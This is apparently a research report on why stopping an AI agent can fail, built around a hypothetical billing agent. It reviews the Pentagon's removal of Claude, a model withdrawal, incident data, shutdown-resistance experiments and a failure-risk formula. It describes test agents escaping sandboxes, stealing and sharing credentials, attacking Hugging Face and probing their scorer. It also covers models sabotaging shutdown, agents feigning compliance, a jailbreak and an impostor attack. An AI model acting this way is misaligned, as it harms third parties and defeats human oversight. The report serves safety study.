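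AI-assisted code isn't necessarily harder for a newcomer to work with. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a web application, some with AI and some without, and new participants then developed the results further without AI. The researchers found no consistent difference between the two kinds of code. The experiment didn't cover months of work by an agent, but together with the previous experiment, it suggests that the main problem may be that all the staff are newcomers to the agent's code.

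*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that no single person ever had to understand an entire software system, as long as the team understood enough between them. The danger is that some parts of the system no longer have anyone who can explain them. One account in Tavantzis and colleagues' review describes a repair that would have taken ten minutes when someone understood the system and took four hours when nobody did. The review collects such accounts but doesn't estimate how common they are.

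This kind of dependence may reinforce itself. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that when people can't understand the code behind a bug, they let AI analyse and fix it, then run tests. Even if the fix works, they still don't understand the code, so they will need AI for the next bug too. Tavantzis and colleagues suspect a similar loop but say researchers have yet to investigate it.

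### Do people lose skills they stop using?

The strongest evidence from programming is about skills people fail to gain. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. InfoQ (2026) reports that, among the 52 developers in the trial, those who asked the assistant to explain concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who delegated may have differed from the rest in other ways.

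Two studies that didn't assign people to use AI had broadly similar results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found that signs of AI replacing practice were associated with slower improvement, though not among those selected for elite competitions. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse after they lost access to it, but people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask for help.

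Medicine offers a more direct test, because doctors can be studied who had the skill before they used AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before they began, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations done without AI. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of such examinations. A change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall, because the study simply compared the two periods.

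A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows for a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill.

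In both studies, the doctors kept doing colonoscopies themselves, and the AI only pointed out possible growths. The billing clerks have stopped sending invoices altogether, so the medical results are weak evidence of how fast the clerks would lose their skills.

Losing these skills also makes it harder to notice that something is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI wears down the abilities people need to oversee it. Theirs is a position paper rather than an experiment, but the concern bears directly on how readily people halt an agent. The clerks who could have taken over the invoices were also the most likely to notice a wrong one. Without them, the finance director needs stronger evidence to justify a halt and is less likely to receive it.

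## What happened when users lost, or had to give up, an AI system they relied on?

The billing company's $3 million stopping cost is invented, but in two cases in 2026 real organisations lost or had to give up AI models. In March, the US Department of Defense ordered its staff and contractors to remove Claude, Anthropic's family of models, within six months. In June, Anthropic withdrew two new models from every customer in a single evening. No agent resisted in either case, and the delays and losses came from people and the systems they had built around the models.

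### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

Claude was the first AI model approved for the US military's classified networks, and until early 2026 it was the only one. The Pentagon's leaders were slow to see how much they relied on it. Palantir, a defence contractor, hosts Claude on secure networks. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic has called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a sign that they might lose access.

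*Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports what Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on a podcast. Michael had asked what would happen if the software went down or refused a request in the middle of the next operation. He said leaders then realised that they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over a contract, which Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the software for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, President Trump told the government to stop using Anthropic's products. Because the Pentagon depended on Claude, the order gave it six months to comply. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security,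 which also barred contractors from using Claude in military work. The military continued to use Claude in the war with Iran after the designation.

### Why some staff dragged their feet

Soon after the order, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for a report carried by Air Force Times. One contractor said career IT staff "hate this move" because they had finally got operators comfortable with AI. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. One official said others were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

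Some of the delay was deliberate, in case the order didn't last. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

Waiting to move off a banned model can make financial sense. Suppose an office has to spend $100,000 to move its workflows to another model, and sees a 40% chance that the ban will end before the deadline. If it moves at once and the ban ends, it spends another $100,000 moving back, so the average cost is $140,000. If it waits until the last month, it pays only if the ban is still in place. Even if the rush raises the price to $150,000, the average cost is 0.6 × $150,000, or $90,000. At these prices, waiting is cheaper whenever the chance of a reversal is above 20%.

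The calculation leaves out any penalty for disobedience and assumes that the office would want its old model back. But it applies even if nobody opposes the order. Staff at the billing company would have the same reason to put off rebuilding manual invoicing if they expected the agent to return within a week.

### What the Pentagon had to replace

The software built around Claude was harder to replace than the model itself. A source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it was "simple to swap out the models". But Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supplies intelligence analysis and helps select targets, also used prompts and workflows that its builders had written with Claude Code. A source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software as well as change the model.

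Any replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said it could take months.

In the meantime, an official told Reuters, staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand, in some cases with Microsoft Excel. Developers were frustrated at losing agents they had created to sift through data.

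Users had also learned Claude's habits and knew which answers to double-check. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that people might over-trust the replacement at first, still checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

These costs resemble three of the four rows in the billing company's table: recovering knowledge, putting people back to work and repairing connected systems. The fourth and largest row, half-finished changes, hardly applies. Kahn described the Pentagon's Claude as closer to a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, with no connection to anything that could act in the outside world. Switching it off couldn't interrupt a billing run and leave thousands of customers with two invoices. The case therefore provides little evidence about the most expensive part of halting an agent that changes records.

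### What was left when the six months ended

The Pentagon's deadline for removing Anthropic's products fell in early September. The Air Force's research laboratory had pressed its contractors to finish slightly sooner, by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). In late August, BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* reported that the Pentagon had removed 90% of Anthropic's products and now expected to finish by the end of September.

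Michael gave journalists the same figure about two weeks later, on 10 September, saying that about 90% of the work had moved and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Both figures are round and may count different things, but they suggest that the last tenth went slowly and didn't include Maven, the hardest job according to early accounts.

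On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The removal took about seven months, a month longer than the order allowed but well short of the 12 to 18 months Saunders had given. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relays the BBC's account and attributes the overrun to Claude's presence in several systems. The outcome shows that a large organisation with strong backing from the top could move faster than a knowledgeable contractor had suggested. Saunders was describing how long certification could take for one system, though, so the estimate could still be right in other cases.

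Accounts differ on how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. In the spring, one of the contractors quoted in Air Force Times had called Claude "the best" and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS in October that the change hadn't hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, and Palantir sells Maven to the military, so both had reason to report a smooth transition. The contractors who predicted trouble also had an interest, since they faced the extra work.

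One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on the government's own platform, where users can't build agents or connect the AI to their inbox, so it may not reflect what the Pentagon lost by giving up Claude. A better-equipped replacement might close much of the gap.

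The removal continued while the courts disagreed about the designation. The government had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the measures before her but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). This partial reversal came a week before the deadline and didn't restore Claude for staff who had bet on a reversal. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026).

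Michael has since said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of who was right in the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals. The Pentagon now uses models from several companies.

### Nine hours in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around those safeguards (a jailbreak) that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive described the jailbreak to the US Treasury secretary on 11 June.

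The next day, the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An administration official told Axios that the government had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the newer one. Both models were still online when the 90 minutes ended.

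A written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the order threatened criminal and civil penalties. Both models had been withdrawn by about 10 p.m., nine hours after the phone call and less than five hours after the written order.

The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A supplier that could have separated its users would have imposed a much smaller loss. Similarly, if the billing company's finance director can stop only the whole agent, stopping it to deal with a refund problem also stops the invoices.

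### Which fallbacks worked

Customers had no notice. *The State of AI*, an online publication, reports that sessions already running on Fable 5 failed and new requests went to a weaker model. It gives no figure for how many customers were affected.

Most users did not lose service completely, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across its Copilot coding assistant the same day but kept Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Notion, which sells workplace software, moved customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. According to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026), that interruption lasted 18 days and 19 hours.

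The main fallback, Opus 4.8, was available but not perfectly reliable. IsDown (2026), a service that tracks outages, lists elevated errors on it a little over an hour after the suspension notice. On 16 June, about one in ten requests to it failed for nearly two hours, according to Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4692*. Displaced users may have overloaded it, but the timing is weak evidence for this because Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records a similar problem on 6 June, before Fable 5 came out.

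An automatic fallback also keeps an agent running after it loses its model, as when Notion's agents switched to another. This suited customers and was consistent with the order, which concerned two particular models. But the fallback would be a serious flaw if someone had withdrawn the model to stop an agent, because the agent program would still hold its credentials and a second model would continue the work. The billing company therefore needs to know whether its agent has a fallback before it assumes that losing the model will stop the agent.

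Agents could also remain on a replacement model after the original became available again. The software company Cosmic told customers in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) that any agents it had rerouted to Opus 4.8 would stay on that model until the customer switched them back.

### What came back

Anthropic restored access in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day.

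Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic trained to screen requests. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 hands blocked requests to Opus 4.8. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes complaints that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. A customer who had built a workflow in the first three days might have had to adjust it twice, once for the withdrawal and once for the return.

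The government and Anthropic still disagree about whether the withdrawal was justified. The government said that hostile users could use the model for cyberattacks. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that the withdrawal would not have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

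Perez notes that the government published neither the order nor its legal basis, which makes its case hard for outsiders to assess. Anthropic's account also calls for caution, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the prospect of the government switching off the company's models could have hurt those plans.

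Anthropic's statement also objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is the number of people who could use Fable 5, and very few of them could have come to rely on it in three days. GitHub's business customers couldn't use it until an administrator turned it on.

### Slow and fast removal compared

| | Pentagon phase-out | June withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
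| Who gave the order | The users' own leadership | The government, to the supplier |
| Who carried it out | Staff and contractors who used Claude | Anthropic |
| Time users had to build on the system | More than a year in some places | Three days |
| Notice to users | Six months | None |
| Time to complete | About seven months | Less than five hours from the written order |
| What users fell back on | Other suppliers' models, and some manual work | Older Claude models |
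| Did the system return? | No | Yes, with tighter safeguards |

The removals differed in almost every row of the table, so we can't tell how much any one cause contributed to the difference in speed. How long people had been using each system probably explains much of the difference in disruption. On 12 June, a Fable 5 user could go back to whatever had worked on 8 June. Many Pentagon users had no recent alternative to return to, and what they had built on Claude took time to rebuild.

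Who carried out the order helps explain the difference in speed. At the Pentagon, the people who relied on Claude also had to remove it, so their reluctance could delay the work. In June, customers' reluctance made no difference, because Anthropic controlled the servers. But Anthropic had its own stake in keeping the models online, and it resisted the phone call before complying with the written order. Both Anthropic and the Pentagon's staff faced penalties for refusing, which may have influenced them more than the evidence of danger did. The billing company could apply this by not giving control of the agent's accounts to the clerks and managers who benefit from it. Their attachment to the agent could still influence the decision to halt it, but couldn't slow the halt once the director had decided.

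In January, Michael also feared that a provider could withdraw, without notice, a model that customers had relied on for a year. Neither case tested this. The closest examples are planned retirements, but customers know those dates in advance and can test a replacement while the old model still works. Requests to the older Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, for example, were due to start failing on 15 June, the same week that customers were adjusting to the loss of Fable 5, according to Claude Marketplaces' *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026).

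Losing a model also differs from halting an agent that has spent months on one project. If the billing company's provider withdrew its model, the agent's notes, scripts and logins would survive, and another model could probably continue from them, though it might misread some notes. If the finance director halted the agent because its work was suspect, the notes and scripts would be suspect too, and somebody would have to check them before any replacement, human or AI, could safely use them. Neither the Pentagon's staff nor Fable 5's customers had to make such a check.

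## What do real incidents show about stops that failed?

The Pentagon's removal of Claude and the June withdrawal were slow or disruptive, but both orders eventually took effect. Perez reviewed about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and found that in most cases of harm, nobody stopped the system.

### Four in five incidents had no stop

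Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify every incident without seeing each other's answers. They excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part. For the remaining 1,213, they recorded what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been possible. The models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been possible. Perez settled their disagreements using rules fixed in advance.

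Perez counts an action as a stop only if it interrupted the harm while it was happening. In 2016, a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez doesn't count the withdrawal as a stop because the harm was already over.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The system was stopped | 241 |
| Somebody could have stopped it but didn't | 340 |
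| The means existed, but nobody had the authority to require a stop | 506 |
| Nobody had built the technology to stop it | 126 |

The last three rows add up to 972 incidents, or 80%. Automatic cut-offs account for only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies, regulators, courts and service providers made the rest.

Missing authority is the largest category partly because Perez classes deepfakes and other fabricated media as legal gaps, on the grounds that the victims mainly lack a legal remedy that works across borders. Perez acknowledges that a reader who gave more weight to the difficulty of screening such content would call many of them technical gaps. The billing company has neither problem, since it has full authority over its own agent.

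### Are autonomous systems harder to stop?

The pattern reverses for what Perez calls agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. In 35 incidents involving such systems, a stop was possible in principle but missing in practice. 30 of these lacked the technology to stop the system, and only 5 lacked the authority. But those 30 cases include 15 vehicles, 8 robots and just 6 software agents, so they provide little evidence about a system like the billing agent.

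Stops were also more common among more autonomous systems. The share of systems that were stopped was 18% for those with no autonomy, 23% for those that assisted a human decision, and 32% for agentic ones. If autonomy simply made systems harder to stop, the share should fall as autonomy rises. The pattern persists after allowing for the type of harm, although the models' classifications of autonomy were among the least reliable in the study.

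Perez can't tell whether institutions are warier of autonomous systems or whether those systems pose greater risks. Another possible reason is that a robotaxi has an identifiable operator and a regulator that can suspend its permit, whereas a deepfake may have neither. Autonomy is also different from access, and the study doesn't record how many accounts a system held or how long it had been running, so it can't show whether systems get harder to stop as either increases.

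Judging by Perez's figures, people also often fail to use the stops they have. Of the 120 agentic incidents, 38 ended in a stop and 82 didn't. There was no usable stop in 35 of those 82, so somebody could have stopped the system in the other 47. That is 57% of the unstopped agentic incidents, compared with 35% of all unstopped incidents. The difference is only suggestive, because it is often hard to tell whether a stop was unused or missing.

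Perez found only two cases of a system resisting a stop. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is clear evidence of a motive to resist, because a car may fail to recognise a traffic stop and a first software fix often doesn't work.

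### What the database misses

The 80% figure is the share of recorded incidents in which the AI was never stopped, not the share of attempts to stop AI that fail. Suppose 1,000 systems start to go wrong and their operators stop 900 before anyone is harmed. If only the other 100 cause harm and enter the database, and 80 of them are never stopped, the database will show no stop in 80% of incidents, even though only 8% of the systems that started to go wrong were never stopped.

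The database includes some near misses, but a stop that prevents harm is less likely to be reported. Other incidents may be reported because of the stop, such as the entry titled "California Regulator Suspended Pony.ai's Driverless Testing Permit". More press coverage of self-driving car suspensions than of other stops, if it exists, could explain part of the higher rate among autonomous systems.

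The database is also more likely to include recent and visible harms, such as deepfakes, than quiet failures inside companies. An agent that kept running for a week after its owner tried to stop it might never appear, especially if only the owner lost money.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Perez used a May 2026 copy of the database, which predates the best-documented case of people struggling to stop a group of agents. That July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. OpenAI had switched off some of its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

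The agents escaped by exploiting flaws in a shared internal server, which they also turned into a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents ran on an OpenAI research model that was never meant for release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

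According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator access to a cluster of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one process to having high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

OpenAI had opportunities to prevent this, and its first attempts to stop the activity were incomplete.

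| Date | What people did | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff traced an alert to the tests but advised that stopping them was "not required" | Agents kept using the server until it failed on 4 July |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, built a new server and restarted the tests | Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July |
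| 13 July | Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems | Agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI halted the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | Other work using the same family of models |
| 23 July | Staff reported that all work using those models had stopped | One overlooked version of the model ran until 29 July |

The decision on 27 June resembles the 47 incidents in which somebody could have stopped an agentic system but didn't. Halting a test would have cost OpenAI far less than a halt in the eighth month would cost the billing company. Staff could see the agents using the server in unexpected ways but didn't think this justified a halt. OpenAI now says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and has since worked on a central system for halting such tests.

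The July restart failed for a different reason. OpenAI had blocked the flaw it knew about and replaced the server, which wiped the old message board. But it had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using that board, and replacing the server did not change what the model had learned. Agents running on this model soon found another way to leave messages.

### Who stopped the attack?

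Perez credits Hugging Face with stopping the intrusion, but Wijk and colleagues found that much of the activity had already ended. At around 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at once. The investigators think an unexpected outside process probably killed them, but don't know what it was.

The remaining agents continued the attack. By OpenAI's timeline, they downloaded Hugging Face's source code almost a day later. So stopping most of a group of agents may not be enough, since those still running could still use the credentials and methods that the others had shared.

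Hugging Face then locked out the remaining agents without knowing where they came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. The company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so it used a downloadable model on its own machines.

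Some agents noticed that they had lost access. In the examples that Wijk and colleagues quote, one considered creating a new credential but lacked the access to do so and decided to wait. Another assumed that the service was overloaded and also waited. A third posted on the message board that its credential no longer worked. None of these agents had received an order to stop, so their reactions don't show how they would have responded to one.

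Tracing the attack to OpenAI took nine days from when the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had left behind. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of OpenAI's server in its records of the attack.

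By then OpenAI had received another alert about its own systems, at 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets and created a new administrator account.

### What access contributed

The agents began with far less access than the billing agent has in its eighth month. Each had an isolated workspace and could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. They gained the rest of their access mainly by finding flaws and collecting credentials that other people had exposed on the internet. The incident shows that a skilled agent can acquire access that nobody granted, but it provides less evidence about privilege creep.

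Credentials that one agent obtained remained useful to other agents. An agent that found 14 working Hugging Face credentials posted them on the message board, where hundreds of agents could use them. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key and other material that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's server, and used them to issue themselves new administrator credentials. Stopping the agents that stole the key had not disabled it, just as stopping the billing agent would not cancel the token in its nightly script.

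OpenAI also found that agents with larger computing budgets for reasoning were more likely to join the message board. The agent that started the board had a limited budget, so it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Limiting each agent's budget did little to limit the project, because agents could hand over their work before they ran out.

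### What the agents were trying to do

Many of the ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI's software scored their answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got them. The investigators classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They judged that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other attempts, though these motives often overlapped.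 The scorer didn't actually check how agents got the codes, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

The agents don't appear to have been trying to keep themselves running. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results might help other agents. One agent with a very large budget left called its own sacrifice "rational". Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

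An agent can be hard to stop even when it is focused on its task. The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test, and that goal was enough to make them seek access, share it and leave it behind for others. A deployed agent may be less likely to behave this way. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its products cut the rate of such attacks during ExploitGym more than 100-fold.

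The evidence about motives has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The inquiry covered events only up to 13 July, so the account of OpenAI's later halt comes only from OpenAI.

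### An agent that obeyed an impostor

An agent that obeys every order to stop has a different weakness, because an impostor can stop it too. In one test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher tried to take control of an agent by changing a display name on the chat service Discord to match its owner's. The agent recognised the deception in the original channel and refused. The researcher then used the same false name to open a private channel, where the agent couldn't see the earlier conversation or its own warnings about the impostor. It accepted the researcher as its owner and began preparing a system shutdown.

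At the billing company, an impostor who halted the agent mid-batch could cause much of the $1.5 million cost of half-finished changes. The agent would still pass a test that measured only whether it stopped.

*Agents of Chaos* suggests giving the agent the owner's permanent user ID, which stays the same in every channel, but calls this only a partial remedy. *ShutdownMod* gives agents a way to verify a digital signature on a shutdown request and tests how they respond to requests hidden in the data they are working on.

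The Hugging Face agents came up with a similar remedy themselves. Anyone could post on their message board under any name, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages. At least 19 posted the public keys needed to check their signatures. But one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Verification can also make a genuine stop order fail. If the finance director can't find the signing key at 10 p.m., a cautious agent will keep working. The company can avoid this by halting the agent at its server or tool interfaces, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether the order is real. Those controls also need protection against impostors, but they don't depend on what the agent remembers from another conversation.

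### What shutdown experiments measure

Incidents rarely show what an agent would do if it knew someone was trying to stop it, but laboratory tests can show this directly. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave 13 models a simple task and the means to interfere with a shutdown mechanism. In more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials even when told not to interfere.

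How often models interfered depended heavily on how clearly and strongly the instructions were worded. Models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though developers normally put standing rules in the system prompt.

These experiments measure willingness, because the researchers supplied the means. In a deployment, the chance that deliberate resistance defeats a halt is:

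chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

A high rate of sabotage in the laboratory doesn't mean that a deployed agent is equally hard to stop, because its attempts may fail. In a hypothetical example, one model tries to prevent 97% of halts but succeeds in only 2% of its attempts, so it defeats about 2% of halts. Another tries to prevent only 5% of halts but succeeds in 60% of its attempts, so it defeats 3%. The second model is slightly harder to stop, although it would look much safer in a shutdown test.

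The two factors may also be linked, since an agent may try more often once it has enough access to expect success. To check this, researchers would have to vary an agent's access while keeping its task and motive the same. No published experiment appears to have done so.

The closest evidence comes from *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models in 142 scenarios. In each scenario, a simulated person leaves an agent to handle a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or hand its work to a replacement. The agents acted to protect their own operation in 26% of runs, and in 70% of those, the person did not get the outcome they needed. In 43% of the self-protective cases, the agent appeared to comply in conversation but never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken.

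The researchers also lowered eight pressures one at a time in 12 of the scenarios. Restricting the agent instead of deleting it had the largest effect, reducing the share of runs in which self-protection blocked the needed outcome from 24% to 12%. The other pressures included how much freedom the agent had and whether anyone would review its actions, but not how much access it had.

When the decision was about giving up access or computing power, agents protected themselves in 69% of runs, more than for any other type of decision. This suggests that withdrawing permissions could provoke resistance. But the result compares different kinds of request and doesn't show how an agent with 40 credentials would differ from one with five. The definition of self-protection is also broad, since it includes arguing, stalling and handing the decision back to the person.

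A more direct experiment could give the same model the same billing task with 5, 20 or 40 credentials and run three versions at each level:

| Version | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Normal instructions, followed by a halt order | How often the agent tries to continue |
| Instructions to keep working despite the halt | How often an attempt succeeds |
| A halt with the model disconnected | How often leftover jobs keep running by themselves |

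About 140 runs at each level would be enough to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attempts from 5% to 15%.

Keeping the motive fixed would be harder, because an agent with access to payments might infer that its work is more important or that the situation is real. Researchers could give every agent the same list of 40 logins but make only some of them work. This would isolate the effect of access on success. It wouldn't show whether agents try more often when they know they have more access, because every agent would believe it had the same amount.

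## How much does the risk of a failed interruption grow with project length?

No published study appears to have followed agents for months and counted how many orders to stop them failed, so any estimate of how the risk grows has to come from a calculation. An interruption at the billing company can fail because the finance director gives the order too late or not at all. Staff may also carry out the order but overlook a credential or a scheduled job, which is a passive failure. Even if they overlook nothing, the agent may still resist successfully.

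### The formula

The calculation needs four inputs:

- h is the chance that nobody gives a needed order in time;
- m is the chance of a passive failure after a timely order;
- a is the chance that the agent resists;
- q is the chance that resistance succeeds.

chance of failure = h + (1 − h) × [m + (1 − m) × aq]

The risk of a failed interruption equals 1 − (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 − aq), because an interruption works only if the order comes in time, staff miss nothing important and no resistance succeeds. The table applies the formula to the billing agent. "Caps" are limits on access, resources or dependence that the company sets in advance and enforces outside the agent's reach.

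| Situation | h | m | a | q | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4% |
| Day 180, no caps | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 37% |
| Day 1, agent resists half of all orders | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 6% |
| Day 180, no caps, agent resists half of all orders | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 52% |
| Day 180, with caps | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 8% |

All these inputs are invented. Real ones would be hard to supply because researchers have no robust way to quantify how reliably an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

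In the second row, late or missing orders account for 25 of the 37 percentage points, passive failures for 11, and successful resistance for only 0.3.

### Which inputs matter most?

The next table shows what the company would gain on day 180, without caps, by halving one input at a time.

| Input halved | Agent resists 1% of orders | Agent resists 50% of orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 52% |
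| h | 26% | 44% |
| m | 31% | 48% |
| a or q | 36% | 44% |

If the agent rarely resists, the company gains most by ordering a halt sooner. Even a flawless technical shutdown would leave a 25% chance of failure, because it can't help when nobody orders a halt. If the agent often resists, making resistance less likely to succeed helps as much as ordering a halt sooner.

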